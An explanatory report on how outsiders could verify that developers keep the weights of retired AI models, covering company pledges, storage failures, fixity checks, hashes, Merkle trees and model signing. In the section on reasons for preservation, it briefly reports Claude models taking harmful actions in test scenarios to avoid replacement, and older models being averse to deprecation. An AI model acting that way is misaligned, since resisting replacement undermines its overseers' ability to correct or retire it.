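# Verifying that the weights of retired AI models are still preserved

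## What developers have promised about retired models

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds to an input. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them. They are stored in ordinary computer files, which the developer can keep, copy, move or delete after it retires the model. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has promised to keep them. The chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has said something similar about a single model. Nobody outside these companies can currently check whether the files still exist. Possible checks range from publishing fingerprints of the files to running an old model again, and they do not all prove the same thing.

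### How a model leaves service

A deprecated model still runs, but its developer has scheduled its withdrawal, while a retired model is one the developer no longer generally offers. Anthropic uses both terms in *Model deprecations*, where it promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI calls retirement "shutdown" and gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models. A retired model can still be running somewhere. Amazon and Google offer Claude models on their own cloud platforms and set their own retirement dates, and OpenAI sometimes lets a developer pay for dedicated capacity on a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying subscribers could keep using it.

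Developers retire models because running them is expensive. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, attributes that cost to the engineering work of keeping each old model compatible with changing systems and to the expensive hardware that must be kept ready for requests. Demand for old models also falls. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose that model on a given day.

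*Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that storing a model of several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies. It puts this at well under 0.1% of the training cost. These are one person's round figures, but a developer would have a serious financial motive to delete old weights only if they were too low by a very large factor.

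If a developer did delete the weights, though, its users would have no way of noticing. Users of a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, only send text to the company's servers and get text back. Once Anthropic retires a model, its servers return a "404" (not found) error for any request to use it, and Google's do much the same. The error means that the company has stopped offering the model, but users would see the same error if the weights had been deleted.

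### Anthropic's commitment and its later wording

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models and of "all models that are deployed for significant internal use moving forward". This commitment does not cover snapshots saved partway through training, abandoned experiments, or models that only a handful of employees tried. Anthropic did not say how much internal use counts as significant.

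The phrase "moving forward" is ambiguous. If it applies only to the models in internal use, the promise covers every Claude model ever released, plus any the company uses heavily in-house from November 2025 on. If it applies to the whole sentence, the promise doesn't cover the oldest models, which Anthropic released and withdrew before that date. The first reading is more natural, because the phrase is right next to the mention of internal models and Anthropic went on to mention being able to make "past models available again". But the wording doesn't rule out the second.

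Anthropic promised to keep the weights "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", so it may keep them longer but has not committed to doing so. Mowshowitz saw a risk in tying the models' survival to the company's, because the obligation would lapse just when a failing firm's property may pass to people who never made the promise. He suggested that Anthropic could commit to having others take over the task for as long as the weights remained unsafe to release. A merger or takeover poses a similar problem, since Anthropic did not define when its lifetime as a company would end.

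Anthropic's commitment does not specify how many copies to keep, where to store them or how often to check that the files are still readable, and it gives outsiders no right to inspect anything. It does state the aim of retaining the ability to offer past models again, which requires more than intact weights. The company also promised to interview each model when deprecating it, record its responses about its own development and use, and store the record with the weights. It did not promise to act on any preferences the model expresses. Between January and August 2026, Anthropic retired at least seven models covered by the commitment, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Opus 4.1.

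In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have and which it uses in training. In the version online in late November 2026, Anthropic restated its promise, writing that it had committed to preserving the weights of models "we have deployed or used significantly internally". The past tense almost certainly means that the promise covers models from before November 2025, a point the earlier wording left ambiguous.

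Of two other changes, one weakens the promise and the other extends it. Anthropic now excepts "extreme cases, such as if we were legally required to delete these weights". The words "such as" make legal compulsion only an example, and the company alone would judge what else is extreme enough. Anthropic also says that it will "try to find a way to preserve these weights" even if it ceases to exist. This covers a longer period than the first promise, but it is only an intention to look for a solution, and Anthropic names no successor or trustee.

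Anthropic has not said whether the 2025 or the 2026 wording applies. *Model deprecations* still links to the 2025 text and describes it as a commitment to "long-term preservation of model weights", without mentioning an exception. If a court ordered the company to delete a model, obeying would break the 2025 promise as written but not the 2026 one, so an outsider would need to know which applies before judging whether Anthropic had kept its promise.

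### OpenAI, Google and the companies that publish weights

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a farewell on social media. TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reproduces the post, which chief executive Sam Altman addressed to GPT-4 when the company removed it from ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. Altman said that OpenAI would "keep your weights on a special hard drive to give to some historians". In one respect he went further than anything Anthropic has offered, since he envisaged giving the weights to someone outside the company. But the commitment is much weaker because it covers only one model, gives no date and names no recipient. If the single hard drive is meant literally, one hardware failure would also destroy the preserved copy.

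OpenAI appears to have no public policy on preserving the weights of its other models. Its list of deprecations covers notice periods, replacements and shutdown dates, but not what happens to the weights. Its January 2026 announcement about GPT-4o gave reasons for the retirement but did not mention what would happen to the weights either. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, one developer asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to weights when a model is deprecated.

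Other users have pressed harder, and 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, traces how their demands shrank. A petition to keep GPT-4o in service had 23,930 signatures by October 2026. A later one, which asked OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research, had 472. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation called for an open release of the March 2025 version. It added that if OpenAI had not yet decided whether to release the model, it could at least publicly promise not to delete it. By October, 量子位 reported, the company had not responded. OpenAI would also have to specify which version such a promise covered, because the name GPT-4o refers to several sets of weights. The company scheduled the earliest version offered to developers for shutdown on 23 October 2026 and two later ones for 14 January 2027.

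Google's language sounds more final. *Gemini deprecations* describes a model after shutdown as "completely turned off", and *Model versions* defines a retired model as one that Google has "permanently deactivated". Both phrases describe the service, which a company can shut down permanently while keeping every file behind it, so they don't establish whether Google keeps or deletes the weights. In *Proposal: Model Escrow and Sunset Open-Weight Release for Gemini 2.5*, an independent developer from the Netherlands asked Google to release that model's weights under a restrictive licence for research and preservation, rather than "deleting them". Google had not said that it would delete anything, and the developer had no way of knowing whether it would. Nobody from Google appears to have replied, and the company does not seem to have made any promise about retired weights elsewhere.

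xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has taken another course and publishes some of its older models. As Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, reported, it uploaded Grok 2.5 to the public repository Hugging Face in August 2025, and said that Grok 3 would follow within six months. Musk repeated the pledge in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Meta and the French company Mistral, both of which Fortune (2025) listed among the developers of open models, have also let outsiders download weights. Once that has happened, the survival of the model no longer depends on its maker, because anyone with a copy can keep it. This does nothing for the models that a company holds back, and releasing a file is not an undertaking to look after it. But a pledge to publish has an advantage over a pledge to store: anybody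 can look and see whether the download is there.

### The reasons given, and what a promise is worth as evidence

Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping old weights. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models that faced replacement took harmful actions to avoid it, and the company hopes that a less final kind of retirement will weaken the motive. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Anthropic adds, "most speculatively", that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects. Outsiders have accepted different parts of this list. The software developer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants companies to archive weights but cannot take the welfare argument seriously. Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, finds the user and research arguments straightforward and gives welfare some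 weight as a precaution, but rejects the safety argument because a developer should never deploy a model it has to placate. The essay *Model weight preservation* welcomes the promise as a precedent but doubts that it helps the models directly, comparing it to storing a person's DNA, which does not keep that person alive.

How much outside proof matters depends on which of these reasons one has in mind. A historian in 2050 needs the files to exist, whether or not anyone in the 2020s could confirm that they did. The safety argument depends on models believing the promise, because a model that resists retirement because it expects deletion will still have that motive if it doubts what it is told. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), written on behalf of a research lab that opposes current retirement practice, reports that older Claude models are considerably more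 averse to their own deprecation than newer ones, so the motive may be fading for other reasons. Anthropic nonetheless includes "the fact that model weights aren't deleted" among the things it plans to tell Claude, which is in no better position than the public to check this. *Proof of retention* reports an impression from informal chats, not an experiment, that models grow suspicious when they consider how they know anything and that cryptographic evidence seems to give them confidence.

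A developer's promise to preserve its retired models does not show that they still exist, because keeping the promise and breaking it look the same from outside. A company that has wiped its retired models can leave the same statement on its website as one that has stored them carefully, and both companies' servers will return the same error to anyone who asks for an old model.

A company that has publicly promised to preserve its models' weights stands to lose more if a former employee reveals a deletion, or if it later tries to bring back a model and cannot. Because storage is also cheap, deliberate and secret deletion is rather unlikely at a company like Anthropic. The promise protects much less against accidents. A file can decay on a disk that nobody reads, or disappear when engineers move an archive between systems, and the company's officers may keep repeating the promise in good faith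 because they don't know about the loss.

No developer appears to have published anything that would help outsiders check whether a retired closed model's weights still exist. There is no public hash of such a model's weights (a short fingerprint computed from a file, which in practice no different file will share), no cryptographic proof that a developer still stores them, and no report by an outside auditor who has examined them. *Proof of retention* calls on developers to post storage proofs at regular intervals and describes the necessary mathematics as mature. Anthropic's commitment of November 2025, the most detailed any of these companies has made, does not include a promise to show anyone the files or evidence of them.

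## What counts as keeping a model intact

Anthropic wants to be able to offer retired models again, but a weights file contains only numbers, with no instructions for using them. Running an old model also requires several other files, most of them tiny by comparison. *Model weight preservation* assumes that people who talk of preserving weights also mean the model's architecture and the code that runs it. That is the sensible way to read Anthropic's promise, given its aim, but Anthropic does not mention any of those other files.

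### What a model consists of

The weights and everything needed to run them make up the model bundle.

| Part | What it does | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds to an input | The model is gone. Training again on the same data would produce a different one, because training involves random choices. |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbers that the model works on, and converts its output back into text | The model takes in and produces numbers that nobody can match to words. |
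| Configuration | Records the model's dimensions and settings, and the format that separates a user's message from the model's reply | Engineers can infer some settings from the weights file, but a wrong guess about the rest makes the output worse or meaningless. |
| Inference code | Carries out the calculations that turn an input into a response | Engineers have to rewrite it, which is hard without a description of the model's design. |
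| Decryption keys | Unlock the weights, if the developer encrypted them against theft | The weights file is as useless as random numbers. |

Nobody can replace lost weights or a lost encryption key. Skilled engineers could probably reconstruct a lost tokenizer, configuration or code, and copies of some of these may exist outside the company. But the work might take months, and the engineers could not be sure they had every detail right without records of the model's old responses for comparison. Inference code also depends on other software and on particular chips, so a developer that keeps only its own code may find years later that it no longer runs.

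### One name, several sets of weights

A product name doesn't identify a single bundle. GPT-4o, for example, covered several snapshots, or versions released on different dates. A developer may also run one snapshot at several precisions (the number of bits used to store each weight). Rounding 16-bit weights to 8 or 4 bits makes a model cheaper to run but slightly changes its responses. Some models also use an adapter, a small file of extra weights that alters how a larger base model behaves. If the developer kept the base model but lost the adapter, it would no longer have the model people used.

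A chatbot's behaviour also depends on things outside the weights, such as the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. A user who wants an old chatbot back would notice if these were missing.

Anthropic promised to keep "all publicly released models" but did not explain whether each snapshot of a model, or each version run at a different numerical precision, counts as a separate model. To make such a promise checkable, a developer would have to list the exact files the promise covers.

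### Five properties of a preserved model

"Preserved" can mean at least five things:

- **Identity:** these are exactly the right bits.
- **Possession:** someone holds them now.
- **Recoverability:** the holder can read all of them back.
- **Runnability:** the holder can make the model work.
- **Durability:** the model will survive likely accidents.

A developer can publish the correct hash of a file and then delete the file, so confirming a file's identity doesn't prove that the developer still has it. A developer that still has the data may also be unable to recover it. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues, 2006) describes a large computer company that closed a research laboratory and had its projects copied to tape. The company kept the tapes, but by the time researchers wanted the data, nobody could tell what was on which tape, and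 there was too much data to index again. Even a developer that can read back every weight may be unable to run the model because the tokenizer is missing. A model that runs today could still be lost if its only copy is on one disk.

A model fails the identity standard if even one bit among trillions has changed. The damaged model might behave almost exactly as before, or it might break. In one common 16-bit format, changing one bit can turn a weight of 0.01 into a number with 37 digits. With such a strict test, nobody has to judge how much damage is acceptable, but a file that fails may still be well worth keeping.

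### Some hard cases

Lossless compression, like that of a zip file, keeps a model intact because decompressing the file restores every bit. Reducing the precision of the weights permanently loses information. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit weight only 16, so nobody can work out the original number from the rounded one. A rounded copy therefore fails the identity test, even if it runs well and the developer stores it in several places. But if the developer only ever offered customers the rounded version, then that version is the model they used.

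If a developer loses the decryption key but still holds the encrypted file, any storage check on that file would succeed, yet the weights would be unrecoverable. Baker and colleagues warn that over long periods keys tend to be lost, leaked or broken, and that if every copy uses the same key, losing it makes all of them useless. A developer could also delete a model on purpose by destroying the key and keeping the file. A convincing check therefore has to cover the unencrypted weights or include evidence that the key still works.

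If the weights survive but the inference code does not, the model cannot be run, though it could still be recovered. Anthropic would then have met the literal terms of its promise without achieving the promise's purpose.

The single hard drive that Sam Altman promised for GPT-4 could pass every test except durability, provided that it holds the complete bundle.

The hardest case to notice is a later version kept under the old name. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples. If an engineer saves the result over the original, the file will be complete and working, and may be well protected, but it will contain the wrong model. Regular users might not notice the difference.

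*Model weight preservation* raises a different doubt, about whether the weights are the right thing to keep. It argues that if AI models can have interests, what matters may be the survival of a particular piece of hardware running the model, or of a single conversation, and storing the weights preserves neither. Keeping all the hardware would be far too expensive. The essay cites estimates from three chatbots that storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost less than $100 a year, and that preserving every machine that ran it would cost a million to a hundred million times as much.

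The essay's cheaper suggestion is to keep the original hardware copy, from which all the others descend. Every exact copy has the same hash, so a hash could not confirm that a developer had done this. Somebody would have to keep track of the physical machine. The essay also proposes asking models whether they would rather have their weights kept exactly or modified, for instance to make them more capable. Some instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 told the author that they preferred modification. A developer that modified its only copy would fail the identity test, but storage is cheap enough to keep both versions. Any exact copy is enough for users, researchers and historians. The case for keeping the original hardware depends on a disputed theory of survival, which the essay itself calls far from certain.

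### How organisations lose data they meant to keep

In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon destroyed G-Drive, the online storage where civil servants kept their working files. Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reported that G-Drive had 125,000 users and no backup. State auditors found that the centre had left it out of its backups because the data were bulky and unstructured, according to 김's *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* (2026). Of the centre's 709 systems, 237 had their backups in the same room as the originals. Only 54 had a disaster recovery system, and just seven of those helped in the recovery. A year after the fire, the government was planning to have disaster recovery in place for 97 major systems by 2028, according to 한's *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도* (2026).

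Retired weights resemble G-Drive. They are very large files that hardly anyone opens, so an engineer looking for savings might well leave them out of a backup. The auditors also found that the centre had turned away fire inspectors in 2024, saying its server rooms were a secure area. AI developers also guard their weights closely and could give the same reason for refusing an inspection.

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, thought its several kinds of backup protected its database, until it needed them and found that almost none worked. On 31 January 2017, an engineer trying to repair a standby database deleted about 300 gigabytes from the main one by mistake. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that staff then looked for the daily backups and found an empty folder, because the backup program was too old for the database and had been stopping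 with an error. The mail server had rejected the program's email warnings. GitLab had not switched on another form of backup for its database servers because it assumed the existing ones were enough. It recovered most of the data only because an engineer had happened to make a copy six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Nobody had been responsible for testing whether the backups could be restored.

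Data can also decay without an accident. In *Keeping Bits Safe* (2010), David Rosenthal, a specialist in digital preservation, reviews two studies of silent corruption, where a file's contents change without the system recording an error. One study followed more than 1.5 million disk drives for 41 months and found over 400,000 cases. The drives belonged to systems designed to repair such damage, but more than 30,000 of the cases were detected only while a system was rebuilding lost data, when it may be too late. The other study, at the physics laboratory CERN, found that about 1.2 bytes in every billion were permanently corrupted within six months. At that rate, a five-terabyte model would have about 6,000 damaged bytes after half a year.

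Baker and colleagues built a simple mathematical model to show how much difference it makes to look for such damage. Imagine two copies of a file, each of which develops a hidden fault after an average time L. The fault goes unnoticed for an average time D, and the repair takes a time R. The file is lost if the second copy fails before someone has repaired the first. The chance of that is roughly (D + R)/L, and since first faults occur at a rate of 1/L, the average time until the data are lost is

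T ≈ α × L² / (D + R)

The factor α is 1 if the copies fail independently, and smaller if a fault in one makes a fault in the other more likely.

Baker and colleagues took L, the average time before a disk develops a hidden fault, to be 280,000 hours, or 32 years, for a good disk of the time. If nobody ever checks the copies, the formula no longer applies, because a hidden fault will almost certainly still be there when the other copy fails. They put the chance of losing the data within 50 years in that case at 79%. If someone checks three times a year, a fault goes unnoticed for 1,460 hours on average, and the chance of loss falls to 0.8%. With the same checks but copies that are not independent, and α at 0.1, the chance is 7.8%.

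They also found that extra copies help much less when they share a weakness. By their figures for faults that show up immediately, each additional independent copy multiplies the expected lifetime of the data by about four million. In their worst case, where one fault quickly leads to others, each additional copy multiplies it by only ten. An AI company that keeps five copies under one administrator's password could lose them all to one mistaken command.

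These percentages come from assumptions about disks made around 2005, so they are not forecasts for a modern data centre. In *Correlated Failures* (2021), Rosenthal calls today's storage media extraordinarily reliable but considers predictions based on that reliability wildly optimistic, because they leave out events such as ransomware attacks that can destroy every copy at once. Experiments can't establish that a storage system is good enough either. *Keeping Bits Safe* treats each bit like a radioactive atom that may flip at any moment. By the same arithmetic, a five-terabyte model would have an even chance of surviving a century without a flipped bit only if its bits had a half-life of about 4,000 trillion years, nearly 300,000 times the age of the universe. Rosenthal advises keeping more copies, making them more independent and checking them more often, while accepting that nobody can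 calculate how many are enough.

### How archives check their files

Archivists call this fixity checking. It usually means computing a file's hash and comparing it with an earlier one (Library of Congress, 2012). If the two differ, the file has changed. The National Digital Stewardship Alliance, a group of American libraries, universities, companies and public agencies, grades this work on four levels, listed in its *2017 Fixity Survey Report*. At the lowest level, an archive checks a file's hash on arrival, or creates one if the file came without one. By the third level, it checks its files at fixed intervals, logs the results and supplies an audit on demand.

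A check only detects damage. To repair it, an archive needs another, undamaged copy, according to the Digital Preservation Coalition's handbook. The Digital Library Federation's *Levels of Digital Preservation* starts with two complete copies in separate places and works up to keeping each copy in a region that faces a different kind of disaster.

Checking a retired model's weights need not take long. Rosenthal estimated in 2010 that hashing a petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes, in a month would use the full capacity of three fast network connections. At that speed, hashing a five-terabyte model takes less than four hours. According to Baker and colleagues, copies on disconnected drives or tapes cost more to check because staff have to fetch and mount them, and the handling can damage them.

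Fixity checks wouldn't reveal that a developer had lost a decryption key or could no longer run its inference code. GitLab's experience suggests a more demanding check, a restoration test, in which staff load the retired model from storage, run it and compare its responses with old ones.

### Loss, deletion and substitution

A developer that loses a model by accident still believes it has the model. Fixity checks and restoration tests are the right remedy, because the developer wants to know the truth and has no reason to falsify the results. Outsiders only need good evidence that the developer runs them.

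A published hash and a log of successful checks don't prove that a developer still has a model, because a developer that had deleted it could keep publishing the old hash and invent the log. To detect a deletion, an outsider has to ask the developer a question that nobody can answer without the file, and repeat the test from time to time because the developer could delete the file after passing.

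A developer can pass even that test with the wrong model, because it holds a complete file and can answer any question about the file's contents. It might have confused two snapshots, or it might have lost the original and presented a closely related model rather than admit the loss. An outsider can detect the substitution only with a record of the original that the developer could not have altered afterwards, such as a hash it published while people were still using the model.

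## What a published hash proves

If a developer publishes a hash of a model's files, anyone who later receives the files can check that they match the originals bit for bit. The hash is only 64 characters long, takes very little computation and doesn't reveal the weights. But it doesn't show that anyone still has the files.

### How a hash works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, which programs usually display as 64 letters and digits. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the usual method. The function first pads the file so that it divides evenly into blocks, which for SHA-256 are 64 bytes long. It then takes a fixed starting value, mixes in the first block, mixes the second block into the result, and continues until the last block, when the result is the hash. Changing a single bit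 anywhere in the file produces a completely different hash.

There are far more possible files than possible hashes, so some different files must share a hash. A secure function makes it practically impossible to find them, in two senses:

- **Second-preimage resistance:** given one file, nobody can find a different file with the same hash.
- **Collision resistance:** nobody can find any two different files with the same hash.

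Collision resistance is harder to achieve, because the attacker can choose both files. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, but it takes 253 people before one of them probably shares a particular outsider's birthday. For a 256-bit hash, finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^128 attempts, and finding a second preimage takes about 2^256. Even 2^128 attempts would take more than ten billion years at a billion trillion per second.

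Outsiders need the hash function to be collision resistant because the developer chooses the file. A developer that planned to cheat from the start could prepare two models with the same hash before publishing it. Weights would suit the search for such a collision well, since tiny changes to billions of numbers barely affect how a model behaves. If a developer instead published an honest hash and then lost the model, it would face the harder task of finding a second preimage, which is a different model that matches the published hash.

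SHA-256 appears to resist collisions, in which two different files have the same hash. Alamgir, Nejati and Bright (2024), in *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT*, point out that it has held up under more than twenty years of scrutiny. The full function puts each block of data through 64 steps, and cryptographers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* reports finding a collision for 31 steps in 1.2 hours. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, made collision attacks on 36 steps practical, but their attack on 38 steps would need about 2^104 operations, which nobody can perform.

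Collision attacks, which produce two files with the same hash, keep improving, and a retired model's hash may have to last for decades. However, an attack discovered in 2040 wouldn't undermine a hash published in 2026, because the developer would have needed both files before publishing the hash. This protection works only if outsiders can prove when the developer published the hash.

### Checking one block of a large file

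To check an ordinary hash, the verifier (the party testing the claim) needs the whole file. A Merkle tree removes this requirement. The developer divides the file into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one value, the root, is left. For a file with four blocks, where H is the hash function, the tree looks like this:

```
Blocks         B1      B2      B3      B4
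Block hashes   h1      h2      h3      h4       h1 = H(B1), etc.
Pairs             h12             h34           h12 = H(h1, h2), etc.
Root                      R                     R = H(h12, h34)
```

Suppose the developer has published R and a verifier wants to check block B3. The developer sends B3 and two hashes, h4 and h12. The verifier then:

1. hashes B3 to get h3,
2. hashes h3 and h4 together to get h34,
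3. hashes h12 and h34 together and compares the result with R.

If the two match, B3 is unchanged. The developer can't get a false block accepted by also sending false values for h4 and h12, because it would have to find a collision to arrive at the same root. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) describes the same procedure for trees of any size. In practice, programs also label each input as a block or a pair before hashing it, so an attacker can't present a pair of hashes as a block of the file.

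The method scales well because doubling the number of blocks adds only one hash to the proof. A five-terabyte model splits into five million one-megabyte blocks, and checking one requires 23 hashes, or 736 bytes, plus the block itself. The full tree takes about 320 megabytes, but the developer only has to publish the 32-byte root.

A Merkle tree can also be much faster to compute than an ordinary hash, because many processors can hash different blocks at once. Gan and Ghodsi made checking a model up to 269 times faster by using graphics chips instead of an ordinary processor.

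### Fixing the format and the list of files

A hash depends on the exact bytes in a file, so the same weights can have many different hashes. Converting a model from a 16-bit format to a 32-bit one can leave the value of every weight unchanged, but it doubles the size of the file and changes the hash. Storing the weights in a different order, or splitting one large file into several, also changes the hash. An engineer who reorganized or converted an archive in these ways could make a fully preserved model fail its check.

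One remedy is to hash the contents in a standard order. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) does this for safetensors, a common format for weights. A safetensors file begins with a list of the model's tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up its layers), giving each one's name, number format, shape and location. The method hashes each tensor together with its name, number format and shape, then sorts the results by name before building the Merkle tree. Moving a tensor within the file therefore doesn't change the root hash, but converting it to another number format does.

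Their method also shows where a file is damaged. In tests on models smaller than two megabytes, it identified the altered tensor every time, though the verifier needed an intact copy for comparison. An archive with several copies could use this to find which part of a damaged copy to replace.

A developer should publish the rules for computing a hash along with the hash itself. If it later has to convert the files, it can first check them against the old hash, then publish a new hash and the conversion program. As long as the conversion is exactly reversible, anyone with the new files can convert them back and check them against the original hash. The developer should also hash the unencrypted files, because re-encrypting a model with a new key changes the hash of the encrypted files.

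The hash also has to cover more than the weights. A manifest lists every file in the model bundle with its hash, and hashing the manifest gives a single value for the whole bundle. If the developer leaves the tokenizer off the list, the check will succeed even after the tokenizer has been lost.

The software industry already has a standard for such manifests, OpenSSF Model Signing, which the Open Source Security Foundation released in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists the weights, configuration, tokenizer and other files with their hashes, and one digital signature that covers the list. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it, so it shows who vouched for the files. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter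 the model.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends this format. It advises against signing each file separately, because users would have to collect and check many signatures and the files could get out of sync. Verifiers should recompute every hash from the files on disk and accept the model only if all of them match.

Companies already use the format for downloadable models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, and IBM signs models in its Granite family. Developers of closed models could use the same tools. Anthropic is familiar with them, since one of its employees co-chairs CoSAI's technical steering committee. But outsiders have no files to compare with a closed model's manifest until the developer lets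 someone see them.

### Proving the date

A developer that posts a hash only on its own website can quietly change it later. To guard against this, it can send the hash, without sharing the weights, to an independent timestamping service. The service signs a statement that it received the hash at a certain time, which proves that the hash existed by then.

A public log serves the same purpose more openly. Sigstore, a free signing service, records each signature in a log that people can add to but not edit. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still check a signature after the signer's short-lived certificate has expired. Google notes that a publisher can't show different versions to different people, because everyone sees the same log. Ali and Cassioli use a public blockchain instead. They point out that an entry shows only that some account registered a hash, so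 readers still need a reliable way to learn which account belongs to the developer.

Neither method stops a developer from registering ten hashes for ten different files and later pointing to whichever one matches the file it still has. To prevent this, the developer has to state which model each hash belongs to when registering it, and outsiders have to watch for extra entries.

Signatures may also age worse than hashes. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected methods, but said that the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards were not among them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency advised that week taking an inventory of public-key algorithms, the family that includes digital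 signatures. It is mildly reassuring for hashes that SHA-256 is not a public-key algorithm and that one of the unaffected standards is a signature method built entirely from hash functions.

Someone who could forge an old signature could backdate a hash. A developer can guard against this by renewing the hash's timestamps with newer methods before the old ones fail, and by publishing the hash where many people will keep copies. For example, copies of a 2026 newspaper prove that a hash printed in it existed by then, without relying on a signature.

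### Why a hash does not show that the model still exists

The argument has five steps:

1. At time 1, a developer computes the hash of a model bundle and publishes it.
2. Nobody can find a different bundle with the same hash.
3. So if someone produces a bundle with that hash at time 2, it is the original bundle, unchanged.
4. The published hash is a separate piece of text, which remains in the log whether the developer keeps the bundle or deletes it.
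5. So if nobody produces a bundle at time 2, outsiders see exactly the same thing in both cases, and the hash gives them no reason to think that the model still exists.

Publishing the hash again every year doesn't prove that the weights still exist, because the developer can copy last year's value. Publishing a Merkle root doesn't prove it either, because a developer could delete five terabytes of weights, keep the 320-megabyte tree and still produce any hash in it. The developer could not produce the deleted blocks, which is why storage proofs require blocks chosen at random.

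A hash alone doesn't even prove that the developer had the model at time 1. Anyone can type 64 random characters, and nobody could tell them from a real hash until somebody produced a matching file. Designers of hashing schemes tend to assume somebody keeps the data. Berghoff's method for checking how a developer trained a model assumes the developer stores the training data anyway. Ali and Cassioli address this by offering to put the file itself on a public storage network, because the root establishes what the right content is but not "where to obtain it". The developer of a closed model can't do that without giving the model away.

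A published hash might still make preservation a little more likely, because a developer that can't pass off a similar model as the original has more reason to keep the original.

The hash is most useful once a copy turns up, whoever has it. If OpenAI does give historians a hard drive containing GPT-4, a hash published in advance would let them confirm that the drive holds the right files. Without one, they would have to take the company's word. The same check would work on a copy found in a bankrupt company's archive, even if nobody who had worked on the model was still around.

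### Publishing at deployment or at retirement

A hash can only reveal changes made to a model's weights after the developer computes it. If the developer waits until retirement, the file it hashes may already be damaged, overwritten or confused with another version, and every later check will then verify the wrong file.

Something similar happened with Pythia, a family of open models whose developer, EleutherAI, published many snapshots from different stages of training. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* examined five generations of uploads of one of these models and found that the latest three contained faulty versions. In one generation, every snapshot was labeled as a different stage but was a copy of the final snapshot from an earlier generation. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how models change during training, reports that hashes exposed the problem because snapshots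 from different stages had identical contents. Checking the faulty uploads against a signed manifest made from them would not have revealed the problem, because the hashes would have matched.

CoSAI advises signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and its release. It also sees value in signing again at release. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so its signatures can't reveal changes made before then. Gan and Ghodsi mention a real case of insider sabotage, in which an intern at ByteDance damaged the company's internal models.

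Publishing the hash at deployment also helps because the developer doesn't yet have a lost model to cover up, and people are still using the model, which makes it easier to establish that the hash belongs to the model they are talking to. The developer needs a separate hash for each snapshot and each precision it offers, but a few hours of computing per version is trivial compared with training and running a model.

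A hash published now for a model that has already retired, such as Claude Opus 3, could not show that the stored files are the ones Anthropic originally released. It would still reveal any later damage or substitution, so publishing one late is much better than not publishing one.

### What a hash reveals about secret weights

Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. A 256-bit hash is too short to contain trillions of bits of weights, and the output of a good hash function gives no clues about the input. Someone could check a guess by hashing it, but there are billions of weights, far too many to guess.

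An outsider can work out the contents of a small file from its hash by guessing. A configuration file, for example, may contain only a few dozen settings, most of them conventional, so the outsider could hash millions of plausible combinations until one matched the published hash. Berghoff states that the intermediate hashes in a hash tree don't leak any information about the data, but this is true only if the data are too unpredictable to guess.

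A detailed manifest reveals more about a model than a single hash does. File sizes would show roughly how many weights the model has, and a list of tensors with their shapes would show much of its design. Separate hashes for each layer would show which layers two models have in common. A developer that keeps such details secret can publish only the root hash and show the rest of the manifest to an auditor.

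Even a single hash lets people check whether two files match. If a company sold the same file under two names, matching hashes would reveal it, which the public might welcome. But a hash would also let buyers of stolen weights confirm that their copy was genuine.

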